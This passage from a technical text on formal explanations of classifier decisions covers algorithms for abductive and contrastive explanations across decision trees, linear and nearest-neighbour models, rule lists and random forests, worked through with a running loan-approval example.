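Many real explanations contain a larger proportion of the features than that. In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) built QuickXplain into their explainers for random forests and boosted trees, but it did not help in their first experiments and they went back to deletion. This is unsurprising given the sizes involved. Their 31 datasets had between 4 and 64 features. On a biodegradation dataset with 41 features, the AXps of a random forest averaged 16.8 features. For an explanation of that length, QuickXplain's worst case is about 77 tests, against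 41 for deletion. On thyroid data with 21 features, the AXps averaged only 2.1 features, and even there QuickXplain's worst case is 18 tests, only 3 fewer than deletion's.

QuickXplain did badly on large formulas too. Marques-Silva and colleagues ran several algorithms on the MUS problems of a 2011 solver competition, with an hour allowed for each. Progression did best overall, ahead of a refined form of deletion that had been the fastest method until then. QuickXplain came far behind both, even with some of the same refinements. The researchers point out that modern programs discard most of the unnecessary constraints by other means before testing constraints one at a time. Most of the remaining constraints are necessary, and QuickXplain wastes the most tests in that situation.

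### Clause D and LBX for contrastive explanations

All of these algorithms also find CXps if P is the property of being a weak CXp. CXps tend to be short, and on the biodegradation data they averaged 4.5 of the 41 features. But two MCS algorithms find them more directly, by using the input with another class that a failed sufficiency test returns. That input may show at once that many features can keep their values.

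The clause D algorithm comes from Marques-Silva, Heras and colleagues, in *On Computing Minimal Correction Subsets*. For a CXp it works like this:

1. Find any input x with a class other than c. Let U be the features on which x differs from v, and hold all the others at their values in v.
2. Ask the solver for an input with another class that agrees with v on the held features and on at least one feature in U. The phrase "at least one" is a single clause, the "or" of the constraints xᵢ = vᵢ for i in U. This is the clause D.
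3. If such an input exists, move every feature on which it agrees with v from U to the held features and go back to step 2.
4. If none exists, return U.

The result is minimal because step 4 has shown that no feature in U can return to its old value while the class stays different.

For the loan applicant, suppose the solver first returns the rejected input (0,0,0,0), so U = {1,2,3,4}. It might next return (1,0,0,1), which reduces U to {2,3}. No rejected applicant has x₁ = x₄ = 1 and also a home or a guarantor, so {2,3} is a CXp. If the solver had returned (0,1,1,1) instead, U would have become {1} and the algorithm would have stopped. The CXp found therefore depends on which counterexample the solver returns.

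Every successful call removes at least one feature from U, and U can't become smaller than the smallest CXp. If that CXp has p features, there are at most m − p successful calls and one unsuccessful call. In practice, a single input may remove dozens of features from U.

*Literal-Based MCS Extraction*, by Mencía, Previti and Marques-Silva, introduces LBX ("literal-based extractor"). A literal is a variable or its negation. Like clause D, LBX starts from an input with another class, but it tests the literals of the undecided constraints one at a time. In a CXp formula each soft constraint is a single literal, so each test checks whether one feature can return to its old value.

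If a test succeeds, LBX also returns every other feature on which the new input agrees with v. If it fails, LBX adds the negated literal to the formula as a fact, since it must hold in every solution from then on. The solver could derive this fact itself, but adding it may make later calls easier. In the loan example, after (0,0,0,0) and (1,0,0,1), LBX tests x₂ and fails, records ¬x₂, tests x₃ and fails again, and outputs {2,3}.

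LBX makes at most one call per variable, plus the initial call. With an extra clause D call in each round, the bound becomes O(min{m, n}), where m is the number of soft constraints and n the number of variables. Mencía and colleagues found LBX consistently faster than the best earlier methods on a range of benchmark formulas. They also describe relaxation search, which finds an MCS with a single call but needs a solver modified to always try to satisfy the soft constraints first.

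Clause D needs an oracle that accepts an "or" over several features, so it can't directly use one that only takes a list of fixed features. Even among solvers, the choice of algorithm depends partly on engineering. In 2026, Izza and colleagues used LBX with a SAT solver for random forests that decide by majority vote. Their MaxSAT explainer for other tree ensembles combined deletion with clause D calls, because LBX would have required substantial changes inside the MaxSAT solver.

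### Getting more out of each test

Some savings work with almost any of these algorithms, and they can matter more than the choice between them.

When a test finds that the held features force the class, a SAT solver can often return an unsatisfiable core, the constraints it used to derive the contradiction. The search can then drop every held feature outside the core. Suppose the search holds {1,3,4} in the loan example. x₁, x₃ and the clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ are enough for a contradiction, so the solver may return {x₁, x₃}, and the search can then drop feature 4 without testing it. A core never leaves out a feature that the search has already found necessary, because that feature's counterexample agrees with v on all the other held features. But the core may contain unnecessary features, so the removal tests have to continue.

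For CXps, the saving comes from the opposite answer. In the earlier deletion search for a CXp, holding feature 1 allowed the rejected input (1,0,0,1). This input also has x₄ = 1, so the search could have held feature 4 too and skipped the last of its four tests.

Counterexamples also help in the search for AXps. When Progression fails to drop a block, it only needs to look for the necessary feature among those on which the counterexample differs from v. In the loan example, trying to drop {3,4} might return the counterexample (1,0,0,1). Since x₄ kept its value, feature 3 must be necessary, and no binary search is needed.

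MUS programs also use model rotation, which alters a counterexample slightly to see whether it also proves another constraint necessary. An explainer could similarly restore the feature just kept to its original value, change another feature that was held fixed, and run the classifier on the result. If the class still differs from c, the second feature is necessary too, and the check takes one prediction instead of a solver call.

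A solver can also reuse information from earlier calls, because successive tests use the same classifier and differ only in which features they hold fixed. Izza and colleagues keep their MaxSAT solvers running throughout the search and store the cores they find. A stored core is valid whenever everything it depends on still applies, and each reuse saves a SAT call.

### Starting from a smaller seed

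Possible seeds smaller than F include the core from a first test with all features held and the output of a heuristic method such as an anchor. If one test shows that holding 60 suggested pixels forces the class, deletion needs only 60 more tests, for a total of 61 instead of 784.

How often this works depends on the heuristic and the data. In the 2019 experiments with boosted trees by Ignatiev and colleagues, nearly all the anchors on the lending data would have qualified as seeds, but almost none of those on the German credit data would have. A failed seed uses one test, but it can still guide the order if deletion starts from F and tries removing the seed's features last. A successful seed limits the search to explanations contained in it, so the search may miss a shorter one that uses other features.

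### Running tests in parallel

An algorithm with several processors can test the removal of every feature at once. If F∖{i} does not force the class, feature i must stay whatever else is removed, by monotonicity. If F∖{i} does force the class, feature i can be removed, but this is guaranteed only if all the other features stay. For the loan applicant, features 2, 3 and 4 can each be removed alone, but removing all three leaves {1}, which doesn't force approval.

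Speculative execution avoids the problem by starting the next test for both possible outcomes of the current one. While one processor tests F∖{1}, another tests F∖{1,2}, which the deletion algorithm will need if feature 1 is removed, and a third tests F∖{2}, which it will need if feature 1 is kept. One of the last two results always goes unused, but the three processors decide two features in the time of one test. Deciding three features takes seven processors and deciding four takes fifteen, so the gains soon level off. *Explanations for over-constrained problems using QuickXPlain with speculative executions* (Vidal, Felfernig and colleagues) applies the idea to QuickXplain. *Parallel MUS Extraction* (Belov, Manthey and Marques-Silva, 2013) studies parallel methods for MUSes more generally.

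### What the order changes

When an algorithm doesn't use cores or reuse counterexamples, the order of the features alone determines which explanation it returns. Progression returns the same set as deletion with the same order, because both keep a feature exactly when the features already kept and all the later ones aren't enough to force the class. QuickXplain and insertion return the set that deletion would return with the order reversed. This is why Progression found {1,3} for the loan applicant, like the first deletion search, while QuickXplain and insertion found {1,2}.

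The order of the tests can't make the result wrong. It also can't change whether the result includes a feature that belongs to every explanation or to none. For the loan applicant, the result always includes steady income, which is in both AXps, and never includes long custom, which is in neither.

The order of the features lets a user express preferences. The first feature that deletion tries to remove stays only if every explanation contains it. If some explanation avoids a whole group of features, deletion will find such an explanation when it tries that group first. Someone who wants a CXp without age or place of birth can therefore put those two features at the front of the list. If either is still in the result, no CXp avoids both. For QuickXplain, the unwanted features go at the end.

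The effect on size can be extreme. Take a classifier with 784 yes/no features that returns 1 exactly when

x₁ ∨ (x₂ ∧ x₃ ∧ … ∧ x₇₈₄)

holds, and an instance in which every feature is 1. If deletion tries feature 1 first, it drops it and must then keep all the others, so the AXp has 783 features. Any other starting feature leads to the AXp {1}. A random order would almost certainly find the short explanation here.

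A common-sense rule is to try the features that seem least important first. Ignatiev and colleagues (2020) offer some support for this rule. They found that CXps correlated strongly with scores from SHAP, a popular method for rating how much each feature contributes to a prediction. For neural networks, bounds on the network's output can also be used to choose the order.

Plain deletion makes the same number of tests in every order, but Progression needs fewer when the necessary features are next to each other. If 40 of 784 pixels are necessary, Progression makes about 380 tests in the worst case. If the ranking puts exactly those 40 last, Progression drops the other 744 in large blocks and finishes in fewer than 60 tests.

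Cores and reused counterexamples give the user less control over which features an explanation keeps. A core may discard a feature that the chosen order would have kept, and a different solver or version may return a different core. Two runs with the same order can therefore give different explanations of the same decision. Both explanations are valid, but a bank that must reproduce the one it gave an applicant should record the solver and its settings as well as the order.

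## Decision trees and other classifiers that need no solver

The algorithms described so far keep the number of sufficiency tests low, but each test may still need a solver call that takes exponential time. For some classifiers, the test needs only a walk through a tree, a sum or a few extra predictions, so finding an AXp or a CXp takes polynomial time.

### Redundant features on a path

In a decision tree, each inner node tests a feature, each branch stands for some of that feature's values, and each leaf gives a class. The following tree computes the loan rule x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃):

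```
x2 = 1?
   yes: x1 = 1?
           yes: approve
           no:  reject
   no:  x3 = 1?
           yes: x1 = 1?
                   yes: approve
                   no:  reject
           no:  reject
```

The path from a tree's root to a leaf explains the prediction, but it can include features that the explanation doesn't need. The applicant (1,0,1,1), who doesn't own a home, follows the path x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₁ = 1 and gets the loan. This path tests three features, but {1,3} is sufficient because anyone with a steady income and a guarantor gets the loan, whether or not they own a home. Feature 2 is on the path only because the tree tests it first.

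A path is redundant if some of its conditions force the class without the others. Three of the five paths in this tree are redundant, since x₁ = 0 alone also explains two of the rejections. Testing x₁ first gives a tree with four paths, but two of them are still redundant. Every tree for the loan rule has at least one redundant path. Without redundancy, every approval path would be either x₁ = x₂ = 1 or x₁ = x₃ = 1, and the tree would need both to cover all the approved applicants. The applicant (1,1,1,1) would then fit two paths, but an input can follow only one.

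A path in a decision tree can be longer than the explanation by any factor. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* with the rule x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ. Whichever feature a tree tests first, a value of 1 determines the class, and a value of 0 leaves the same rule over the remaining features. Every tree for this rule therefore has a path on which the first m − 1 features tested equal 0 and the last equals 1, even though the last feature alone explains the class.

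They also measured redundancy in trees that two programs learned from public datasets. Interpretable AI, a tool designed to produce interpretable trees, was limited to a depth of 6, and on average 32.1 percent of the paths in its trees were redundant. The average was 46.9 percent for ITI, which had no depth limit. The table gives some of the results for Interpretable AI.

| Data | Paths in the tree | Redundant paths | Share of the feature space they cover | Redundant features on those paths (average) |
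|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car evaluation | 22 | 86% | 89% | 45% |
| Lending | 23 | 73% | 80% | 25% |
| Spam e-mail | 32 | 37% | 12% | 19% |
| Census income | 42 | 33% | 25% | 25% |
| Letter recognition | 64 | 1% | 0% | 20% |

In such shallow trees, an AXp often leaves out few of the features on the path, since a quarter of six is only one or two. The reduction is larger in deep trees. On thyroid data, ITI learned a tree with a path of length 40 whose AXps contain five or six features. Part of that difference is due to repeated tests, since the dataset has only 21 features and the path must test some of them more than once.

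All 24 example trees that Izza and colleagues list from textbooks and articles also have redundant paths. So do four trees from OSDT and GOSDT, programs that search for optimal sparse trees. In these four, between 55 and 75 percent of the paths are redundant. Izza and colleagues conclude that decision trees should not count as interpretable if that means having short explanations. But they also found that removing the redundancy takes almost no time, which softens this conclusion.

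### Explanations from conflicting paths

To explain a tree's decision, an algorithm can compare the instance with every path that ends in another class. For each path, it collects the features whose values in the instance violate the path's conditions. These features form the path's conflict set.

| Path to rejection | Conflict set for (1,1,1,1) | Conflict set for (1,0,1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1, x₁ = 0 | {1} | {1,2} |
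| x₂ = 0, x₃ = 0 | {2,3} | {3} |
| x₂ = 0, x₃ = 1, x₁ = 0 | {1,2} | {1} |

Holding any feature in a path's conflict set blocks that path. If none of those features is held, the free features can take whatever values the path requires, and the input ends in another class. This assumes that every leaf is reachable, so that no path contradicts itself. A set of features is therefore a weak AXp exactly when it is a hitting set of the conflict sets, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. The AXps are the minimal hitting sets.

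The CXps are the conflict sets that have no other conflict set as a proper subset. Changing the features in a conflict set is enough to move the instance onto that set's path, so every conflict set is a weak CXp. Conversely, any input with another class follows one of these paths and must differ from the instance on every feature in that path's conflict set.

For (1,1,1,1), the set {1,2} is not minimal because it contains {1}, so the CXps are {1} and {2,3}. Their minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}, the same AXps as before. For (1,0,1,1), the CXps are {1} and {3}, and the only AXp is {1,3}.

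A version of the deletion algorithm finds one AXp by keeping a running count of the features in each conflict set that have not been deleted.

```
hit(sets, order)
    X ← F
    count[s] ← number of features in s, for each set s
    for each feature i, following order
        if no set s containing i has count[s] = 1
            X ← X ∖ {i}
            subtract 1 from count[s] for each s containing i
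    return X
```

For (1,1,1,1), the sets {1}, {2,3} and {1,2} start with counts 1, 2 and 2. The algorithm keeps feature 1 because it is the only feature in {1}. It drops feature 2, which lowers the other two counts to 1, and then must keep feature 3 to hit {2,3}. Feature 4 is in none of the sets, so the algorithm drops it and returns {1,3}.

Suppose the tree has q paths to other classes. For each of the m features, the algorithm checks every conflict set at most twice, so it runs in O(mq) time. Finding all the CXps requires comparing every pair of conflict sets, which takes O(mq²) time. Even a tree with 64 leaves has fewer than 2,000 such pairs.

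Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva proved in *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* (2021) that all the CXps of a decision tree's prediction can be listed in polynomial time. The list is short because each path in the tree contributes at most one CXp. A feature belongs to some AXp exactly when it belongs to some CXp, so the list also identifies every feature that can appear in an AXp. There can be exponentially many AXps, and finding a smallest one is NP-hard even for a tree.

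With numerical features, the path's conditions can make an explanation more general. Suppose an applicant earns 41,237 a year and the path requires an income above 30,000. An ordinary AXp would fix the income at 41,237, whereas a path explanation states only that it is above 30,000. To find such an explanation, the algorithm compares the applicant's path, rather than the applicant's own values, with each path to another class. Two paths conflict on a feature if no value of that feature fits both.

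The features in a minimal path explanation always form an AXp of the instance, but an AXp may include features that the path never tests. For example, the applicant (1,1,1,1) follows the path x₂ = 1, x₁ = 1, so the path explanation is {1,2}. The set {1,3} is also an AXp for this applicant, although the path does not test feature 3.

### Testing a tree without listing its paths

The deletion algorithm can compute a single AXp without a list of conflict sets. It answers each sufficiency test by walking down the tree from the root. At each node, it follows the branch that matches the instance if the tested feature is held, and every branch if the feature is free. If it reaches a leaf with another class, the held features are not sufficient. Each walk visits a node at most once, and an AXp takes at most m walks. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva introduced a polynomial-time check of this kind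 in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020).

In their 2022 paper they also translate the tree into a Horn formula, in which each clause contains at most one variable that is not negated. A program can decide such a formula in linear time. One variable per feature indicates that the feature is free. One variable per node indicates that every route from that node to a leaf with another class must stay closed. The clauses express four rules:

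1. The routes from the root must stay closed.
2. If the routes from a node must stay closed, the same holds for each child whose branch fits the instance.
3. If the node's feature is free, it also holds for the other children.
4. At a leaf with another class this is impossible.

For the applicant (1,1,1,1), these rules imply that feature 1 can't be free and that features 2 and 3 can't both be free. Freeing as many features as possible leaves {1,2} or {1,3} fixed. The formula can also include background rules that exclude impossible inputs, and the reasoning stays fast as long as those rules are Horn clauses too.

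In the published results, both methods averaged 0.003 seconds or less per AXp on each dataset with the Interpretable AI trees. With the larger ITI trees, the slowest average was 0.11 seconds. The Horn formula was faster on about two thirds of the trees, but both methods are so fast that the choice between them hardly matters.

### Monotonic classifiers

A classifier κ is monotonic if raising a feature's value never lowers the predicted class. This requires an order on each feature's values and on the classes. Formally, κ(a) ≤ κ(b) whenever aᵢ ≤ bᵢ for every feature i. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (2021) gives the example of a classifier that computes a final grade from several marks.

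Testing whether a set X is sufficient for such a classifier takes only two predictions. The test uses two inputs that agree with the instance on X. Every free feature has its lowest value in the first input and its highest in the second. Every other input that agrees with the instance on X lies between these two, so its class does as well. X is therefore sufficient exactly when both inputs get class c. With this test, the deletion algorithm finds an AXp with at most 2m predictions.

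The loan rule is monotonic, so checking the two extreme inputs is enough to tell whether a set of features is sufficient. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), fixing features 1 and 3 gives the extremes (1,0,1,0) and (1,1,1,1). The bank approves both, so {1,3} is sufficient. Fixing only feature 1 gives the lower extreme (1,0,0,0), which the bank rejects, so {1} is not sufficient.

This test does not need access to the classifier's internals, so the classifier could even be a large neural network, but it must be monotonic. If an expected pattern such as "more income never hurts" has exceptions, both extremes can have the same class while some input between them has another, and the test will not detect this.

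### Linear and naive Bayes classifiers

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The loan rule can take this form too. The bank approves exactly when

4x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ > 5.

The applicant (1,1,1,1) scores 9, which is 4 above the threshold. This margin is the slack. Freeing a feature can lower the score by at most

δᵢ = wᵢvᵢ − min { wᵢz : z ∈ Dᵢ },

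where wᵢ is the feature's weight and z ranges over its possible values. Here the possible losses are 4, 2, 2 and 1. The features contribute to the sum independently, so in the worst case all the free features reach their maximum loss together. For a class above the threshold, X is therefore sufficient exactly when

Σ δᵢ over all i ∉ X < slack.

For a class below the threshold, the test uses the largest possible gains instead.

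Sorting the losses gives a smallest AXp. The algorithm frees the features with the smallest losses first and stops before the total reaches the slack. No other choice can free more features. In the example, it frees feature 4 for a loss of 1 and then feature 2 or 3 for a total of 3. Freeing the other one too would add 2 and exceed the slack, so the result is {1,3} or {1,2}. For a smallest CXp, the algorithm adds the features with the largest losses first until their total reaches the slack. In the example, feature 1 alone is enough. Sorting takes O(m log m) steps.

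The example also shows why a weight is a poor substitute for an explanation. Feature 4 has a positive weight but is in no AXp or CXp. Its loss is 1 and the other losses are all even, so adding it never raises a total from below 4 to 4 or more.

A naive Bayes classifier assumes that features are independent given the class, so it computes the odds of a class by multiplying the prior odds by one factor for each feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the same test applies. Suppose the odds in favour of the predicted class are 32 to 1, and changing features 1, 2 and 3 can divide these odds by at most 16, 8 and 2. Freeing features 2 and 3 leaves the odds at 2 to 1 in the worst case, so {1} is an AXp. Freeing feature 1 alone also leaves them at 2 to 1 in the worst case, but freeing another feature as well could bring them to 1 to 1 or lower. The only other AXp is therefore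 {2,3}.

With more than two classes, the sufficiency test must compare the predicted class with each of the others, and each comparison has its own slack and losses. The test still takes only a few sums, but one sorted list may no longer give a smallest AXp. With two classes, a program can list all AXps of a naive Bayes classifier with polynomial delay, meaning the wait for each new one is polynomial. Marques-Silva contrasts this with decision trees, for which the CXps can be listed quickly.

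### Nearest neighbours

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new input the majority class among the k closest ones. Showing these neighbours can help explain a prediction, but if each is an image of 784 pixels, it doesn't reveal which pixels mattered. In *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025) worked out when the sufficiency test is easy for two classes and odd k. Whether it is easy depends on k and on how the classifier measures distance.

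| Distance | k = 1 | Fixed k ≥ 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean (straight-line) | polynomial | polynomial |
| Sum of absolute differences | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Number of differing yes/no features | polynomial | coNP-complete |

A coNP-complete test is as hard as showing that a SAT formula has no solution. When the test is this hard, computing a subset-minimal explanation is also intractable unless P = NP.

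For k = 1 and either of the last two distances, the test only has to try one input per stored example of the other class. That input keeps the instance's values on the held features and copies the example's values on the free ones. If the classifier assigns any of these inputs to the other class, the held features are not sufficient.

No other inputs need checking. Suppose some counterexample z has the stored example y as its nearest neighbour. Changing the free features of z to match y brings z closer to y by some amount r. By the triangle inequality, this change can't bring z closer to any other stored example by more than r. So y is still the nearest neighbour, and the test checks the altered input.

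This argument fails for Euclidean distance, but under that distance the inputs closer to one example than to another are those that satisfy a linear inequality. The test goes through the possible groups of nearest neighbours and checks whether the corresponding inequalities have a solution in which the held features keep their values. Each check is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time, but the number of groups grows quickly with k. With 500 examples in each class and k = 5, a single test may involve about 2.6 trillion linear programs, so the method is impractical unless k is very small.

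The hardness proof for the sum of absolute differences is short. Take positive integers v₁, …, vₙ and k = 3. Place one example of class 1 at (0, …, 0), another of class 1 at (2v₁, …, 2vₙ), and two examples of class 0 at the midpoint (v₁, …, vₙ). An input gets class 1 only if it is at least as close to both ends as to the midpoint. In each coordinate it can do no better than take the value 0 or 2vᵢ, which brings it vᵢ closer to one end than to the midpoint but leaves it vᵢ farther from the other end. Both conditions hold only if the integers at 0 and the integers at 2vᵢ have the same sum. Asking whether any input gets class 1 is therefore the same as asking whether the integers can be split into two groups with equal sums, a well-known NP-complete problem. (The full proof moves the two midpoint examples slightly apart, using extra features that the test holds fixed.)

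Smallest explanations are harder still to find. Finding a smallest AXp is NP-hard for all three distances, even with k = 1. For yes/no features, finding the nearest input with another class amounts to finding a smallest CXp and is also NP-hard. With k = 1, Barceló and colleagues could still use integer programming and SAT to compute explanations in under two minutes for data with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. For one handwritten 4, the nearest image classified as a 9 differed in 13 of 784 pixels.

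### Compiling the classifier first

If a classifier has no fast test, a program can sometimes compile it into a form that does. The program compiles the classifier once and can then explain any number of decisions. Shih and colleagues did this in 2018 by compiling classifiers into decision diagrams.

The two nodes that test x₁ in the loan tree lead to the same results, so a decision diagram can merge them into one. The sufficiency test walks the diagram as it would a tree, but marks visited nodes so that it enters each only once. This works if no path tests the same feature twice, because otherwise a free feature could take two different values on one path. *On Efficiently Explaining Graph-Based Classifiers* covers trees and several related models in one framework and shows how to find one AXp or one CXp for each in polynomial time. Listing all the CXps path by path is less practical on a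 diagram, since a small diagram can contain exponentially many paths.

A more flexible target is d-DNNF, short for deterministic decomposable negation normal form. This is a formula built from "and", "or" and negated variables with two restrictions. The parts of an "and" share no variables, and at most one part of an "or" can be true at a time. The loan rule in this form is

x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ x₃)).

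The restrictions make it easy to count the inputs that satisfy the formula, because the counts multiply at each "and" and add at each "or", after adjusting for variables missing from a part. Testing {1} for the applicant (1,1,1,1) means setting x₁ = 1 and counting over the other three features. Two combinations of x₂ and x₃ satisfy the part x₂, and one satisfies the part ¬x₂ ∧ x₃, which makes three. Multiplying by the two values of x₄ gives six approvals out of eight inputs, so {1} is not sufficient. With x₃ = 1 as well, the count is four out of four, so {1,3} is sufficient. The same count gives the share of approvals used to check a probabilistic AXp.

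The drawback is the one that Ignatiev and colleagues raised, the size of the compiled form. Consider the rule

(x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄) ∨ … ∨ (x₃₉ ∧ x₄₀).

A decision diagram that tests the features in this order needs only 40 inner nodes. If it tests all the odd-numbered features first, it needs more than a million nodes to record which of them equal 1. A good order keeps this diagram small, but for some functions every order gives an exponentially large one. Compilation therefore suits a classifier of moderate size when many of its decisions must be explained.

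Finite automata, which read a word one character at a time and then accept or reject it, have the same strengths and weaknesses. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026), in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions*, treat each position in the word as a feature. In one example, an automaton reading bbbbb reaches an accepting state after two characters, which suggests the explanation {1,2}, but the b in position 3 is enough on its own if the word has five letters. They also show that a classifier can be very large in compiled form and still have short explanations, using a family of languages for which every deterministic automaton needs at least 2ⁿ states but no explanation exceeds a fixed number of characters.

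### Explanations from data alone

The last method uses only a table of inputs and their classes, which may come from training data or from querying the classifier. A set X is sufficient for the sample if every row that agrees with the instance on X has class c. Checking this only requires scanning the rows, so the method works even if the model is secret or too complicated to translate into constraints.

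The computation is the same as for a decision tree, with rows in place of paths. For each row with another class, the algorithm collects the features on which the row differs from the instance. These sets are weak CXps for the sample. The minimal ones are the CXps, and their minimal hitting sets are the AXps. In a table with n rows, Cooper and Amgoud's algorithm in *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) finds one AXp in O(m²n) steps. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez, 2025) reduced this to O(mn) with counters like those above. No algorithm can do much better, because building the sets already takes O(mn). Listing all the CXps takes O(mn²), because it compares every pair of rows. As with trees, there can be far more AXps than CXps. If the CXps are ten separate pairs of features, each AXp takes one feature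 from each pair, so there are 1,024 AXps.

The experiments covered 30 datasets with 10 to 250 features and from 1,000 to over a million rows. Computing one AXp took at most 71.3 seconds, and one CXp at most 16.3 seconds. The AXp times exclude the time spent computing the complete list of CXps, which the search used as its starting point. Computing that list took more than 250 seconds on seven datasets and almost nine hours on the slowest. The O(mn) algorithm doesn't need the list, so these experiments don't show its total running time.

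The approach's guarantee covers only the rows in the table. The next table shows how the explanations for the approved applicant (1,1,1,1) change as the sample grows.

| Rejected applicants in the sample | AXps for the sample |
|---|---|
| (0,0,0,0), (0,1,0,1), (1,0,0,0) | {3}, {1,2}, {1,4} |
| the same three and (0,1,1,1) | {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} |
| the same four and (1,0,0,1) | {1,2}, {1,3} |

With three rejected applicants, a guarantor alone seems to guarantee the loan, and long custom appears in an AXp although the bank ignores it. The AXps match the true ones only after the fifth rejected applicant is added. Marques-Silva and colleagues call sample-based AXps optimistic because new rows may show that an AXp needs more features. Sample-based CXps are pessimistic, since fewer changes may turn out to be enough once rows are added. If the classes in the table come from the classifier, each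 CXp is still a weak CXp because it is based on a real counterexample.

Two explanations from the same sample can also contradict each other. In the first row of the table, {3} explains the approval by the applicant having a guarantor. For the rejected applicant (0,1,0,1), the lack of a steady income is an AXp. Someone with a guarantor but no steady income fits both explanations, so the bank would have to both approve and reject the same application. True AXps can't conflict like this, because they cover every possible input and the classifier gives each input only one class.

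Numerical features make the problem worse. If nobody else in the table earns exactly 41,237, fixing income at that value excludes every other row. Income alone is then an AXp for the sample, whatever role it plays in the classifier. Grouping incomes into ranges helps, but the explanation depends on where the ranges begin and end.

If the classes in the table are the outcomes recorded in the training data, the classifier may predict a different class for some rows. The result then describes a pattern in the bank's records and may not explain what the classifier did.

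## Rule lists, random forests and boosted trees

Nobody knows a fast sufficiency test for rule lists or for ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees, even though these classifiers look about as simple as a decision tree. To explain one, a program translates it into constraints and calls a solver for each test.

### A rule list as a SAT problem

A rule list, also called a decision list, is a chain of rules in which the first rule that applies decides the class. The loan rule x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) can take this form:

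```
1.  if x1 = 0         reject
2.  else if x2 = 1    approve
3.  else if x3 = 1    approve
4.  else              reject
```

Marques-Silva encodes a rule list by describing every way it could return a class other than the predicted one. The prediction changes if the condition of a rule for another class holds and no earlier rule for the predicted class applies. The encoding can ignore earlier rules for other classes, because the prediction also changes if one of them applies.

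For the approved applicant (1,1,1,1), the rules that could change the class are 1 and 4. Let f₁ and f₄ be true when these rules can decide the outcome. Then

f₁ ↔ ¬x₁,  f₄ ↔ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃,  f₁ ∨ f₄,

where ↔ means that both sides have the same truth value. Written as clauses, this becomes:

| Meaning | Clauses |
|---|---|
| f₁ ↔ ¬x₁ | ¬f₁ ∨ ¬x₁ and f₁ ∨ x₁ |
| f₄ ↔ ¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₃ | ¬f₄ ∨ ¬x₂, ¬f₄ ∨ ¬x₃ and f₄ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃ |
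| some rejecting rule decides | f₁ ∨ f₄ |

These six clauses are the hard part of the formula, and the soft part consists of x₁, x₂, x₃ and x₄. To test whether {1,3} is sufficient, the solver adds x₁ and x₃. The first clause and x₁ imply that f₁ is false, so f₄ must be true. But then ¬f₄ ∨ ¬x₃ requires x₃ to be false, which contradicts the assumption that x₃ is true. No rejected applicant therefore has both a steady income and a guarantor, so {1,3} is sufficient.

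To test {1,4}, the solver adds x₁ and x₄ instead. Again f₁ is false and f₄ is true, which makes x₂ and x₃ false. This time there is no contradiction, and the solution (1,0,0,1) is a counterexample. Every step in these two tests is unit propagation, in which a clause has only one way left to be true and the solver sets the variable accordingly. On larger formulas, the solver often runs out of such clauses and has to guess a value, then go back if the guess fails.

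A feature with more than two values needs several variables. In Marques-Silva's example, x₄ can be 0, 1 or 2. The list returns 0 if x₁ = 1, otherwise 1 if x₂ = 1, otherwise 0 if x₄ = 1, otherwise 1. The encoding has one variable for each value of x₄, and extra clauses make exactly one of them true. For the instance (0,0,1,2), with class 1, the only AXp is {1,4}. Fixing x₁ at 0 blocks the first rule, and fixing x₄ at 2 blocks the third.

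A long rule list can be as hard to analyse as any SAT problem. Suppose every rule approves and only the final "else" rejects, so an applicant is rejected only when no rule applies. The rule "if x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0" does not apply exactly when the clause ¬x₁ ∨ x₂ is true, so any set of clauses can be turned into such a list, with one rule per clause. The list rejects someone exactly when all the clauses can be satisfied at once. Even so, Marques-Silva reports that computing explanations for rule lists is very efficient in practice.

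A rule set has no order, so two rules with different classes may apply to the same input, in which case the set does not define a classifier. One SAT call can check for this by looking for an input that matches rules of two classes. If none exists and every input matches some rule, the encoding is simpler than for a rule list, because the class changes exactly when no rule for the predicted class applies.

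### Why a forest is harder than a tree

A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data. In the original version, each tree votes for a class and the forest predicts the class with the most votes.

For a single tree, the sufficiency test visits each leaf at most once. In a forest, a counterexample reaches one leaf in every tree, and the conditions on all these paths must be compatible. With 100 trees of 20 leaves each, there are 20¹⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. Most have incompatible conditions, but no known method can always avoid searching for those that give a counterexample.

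Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of features is an AXp of a random forest's prediction is D^P-complete. A problem in the complexity class D^P combines a question from NP with one from coNP, and its answer is "yes" only if both answers are. Whether the set forces the predicted class is a coNP question, because a single counterexample proves a "no". Whether every feature in the set is necessary is an NP question, because one counterexample per feature proves a "yes". "Complete" means that every other problem in D^P can be translated into this AXp problem in polynomial time.

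The proof starts from DNF formulas, which join several terms with "or", each term being an "and" of variables and negated variables. Deciding whether a set of literals is a prime implicant of a DNF formula was already known to be D^P-complete. The proof turns any such formula with n terms into a forest with 2n − 1 trees:

1. For each term, add a tree that checks the term's literals one by one. It votes 0 at the first literal that fails and 1 if they all hold.
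2. Add n − 1 trees that consist of a single leaf and always vote 1.

If at least one term is true, class 1 gets at least n of the 2n − 1 votes and wins. If no term is true, it gets only the n − 1 votes of the constant trees and loses. The forest therefore computes the formula, and its AXps for an input of class 1 are the formula's prime implicants that the input satisfies.

The loan rule in this form is (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃), so its forest has three trees.

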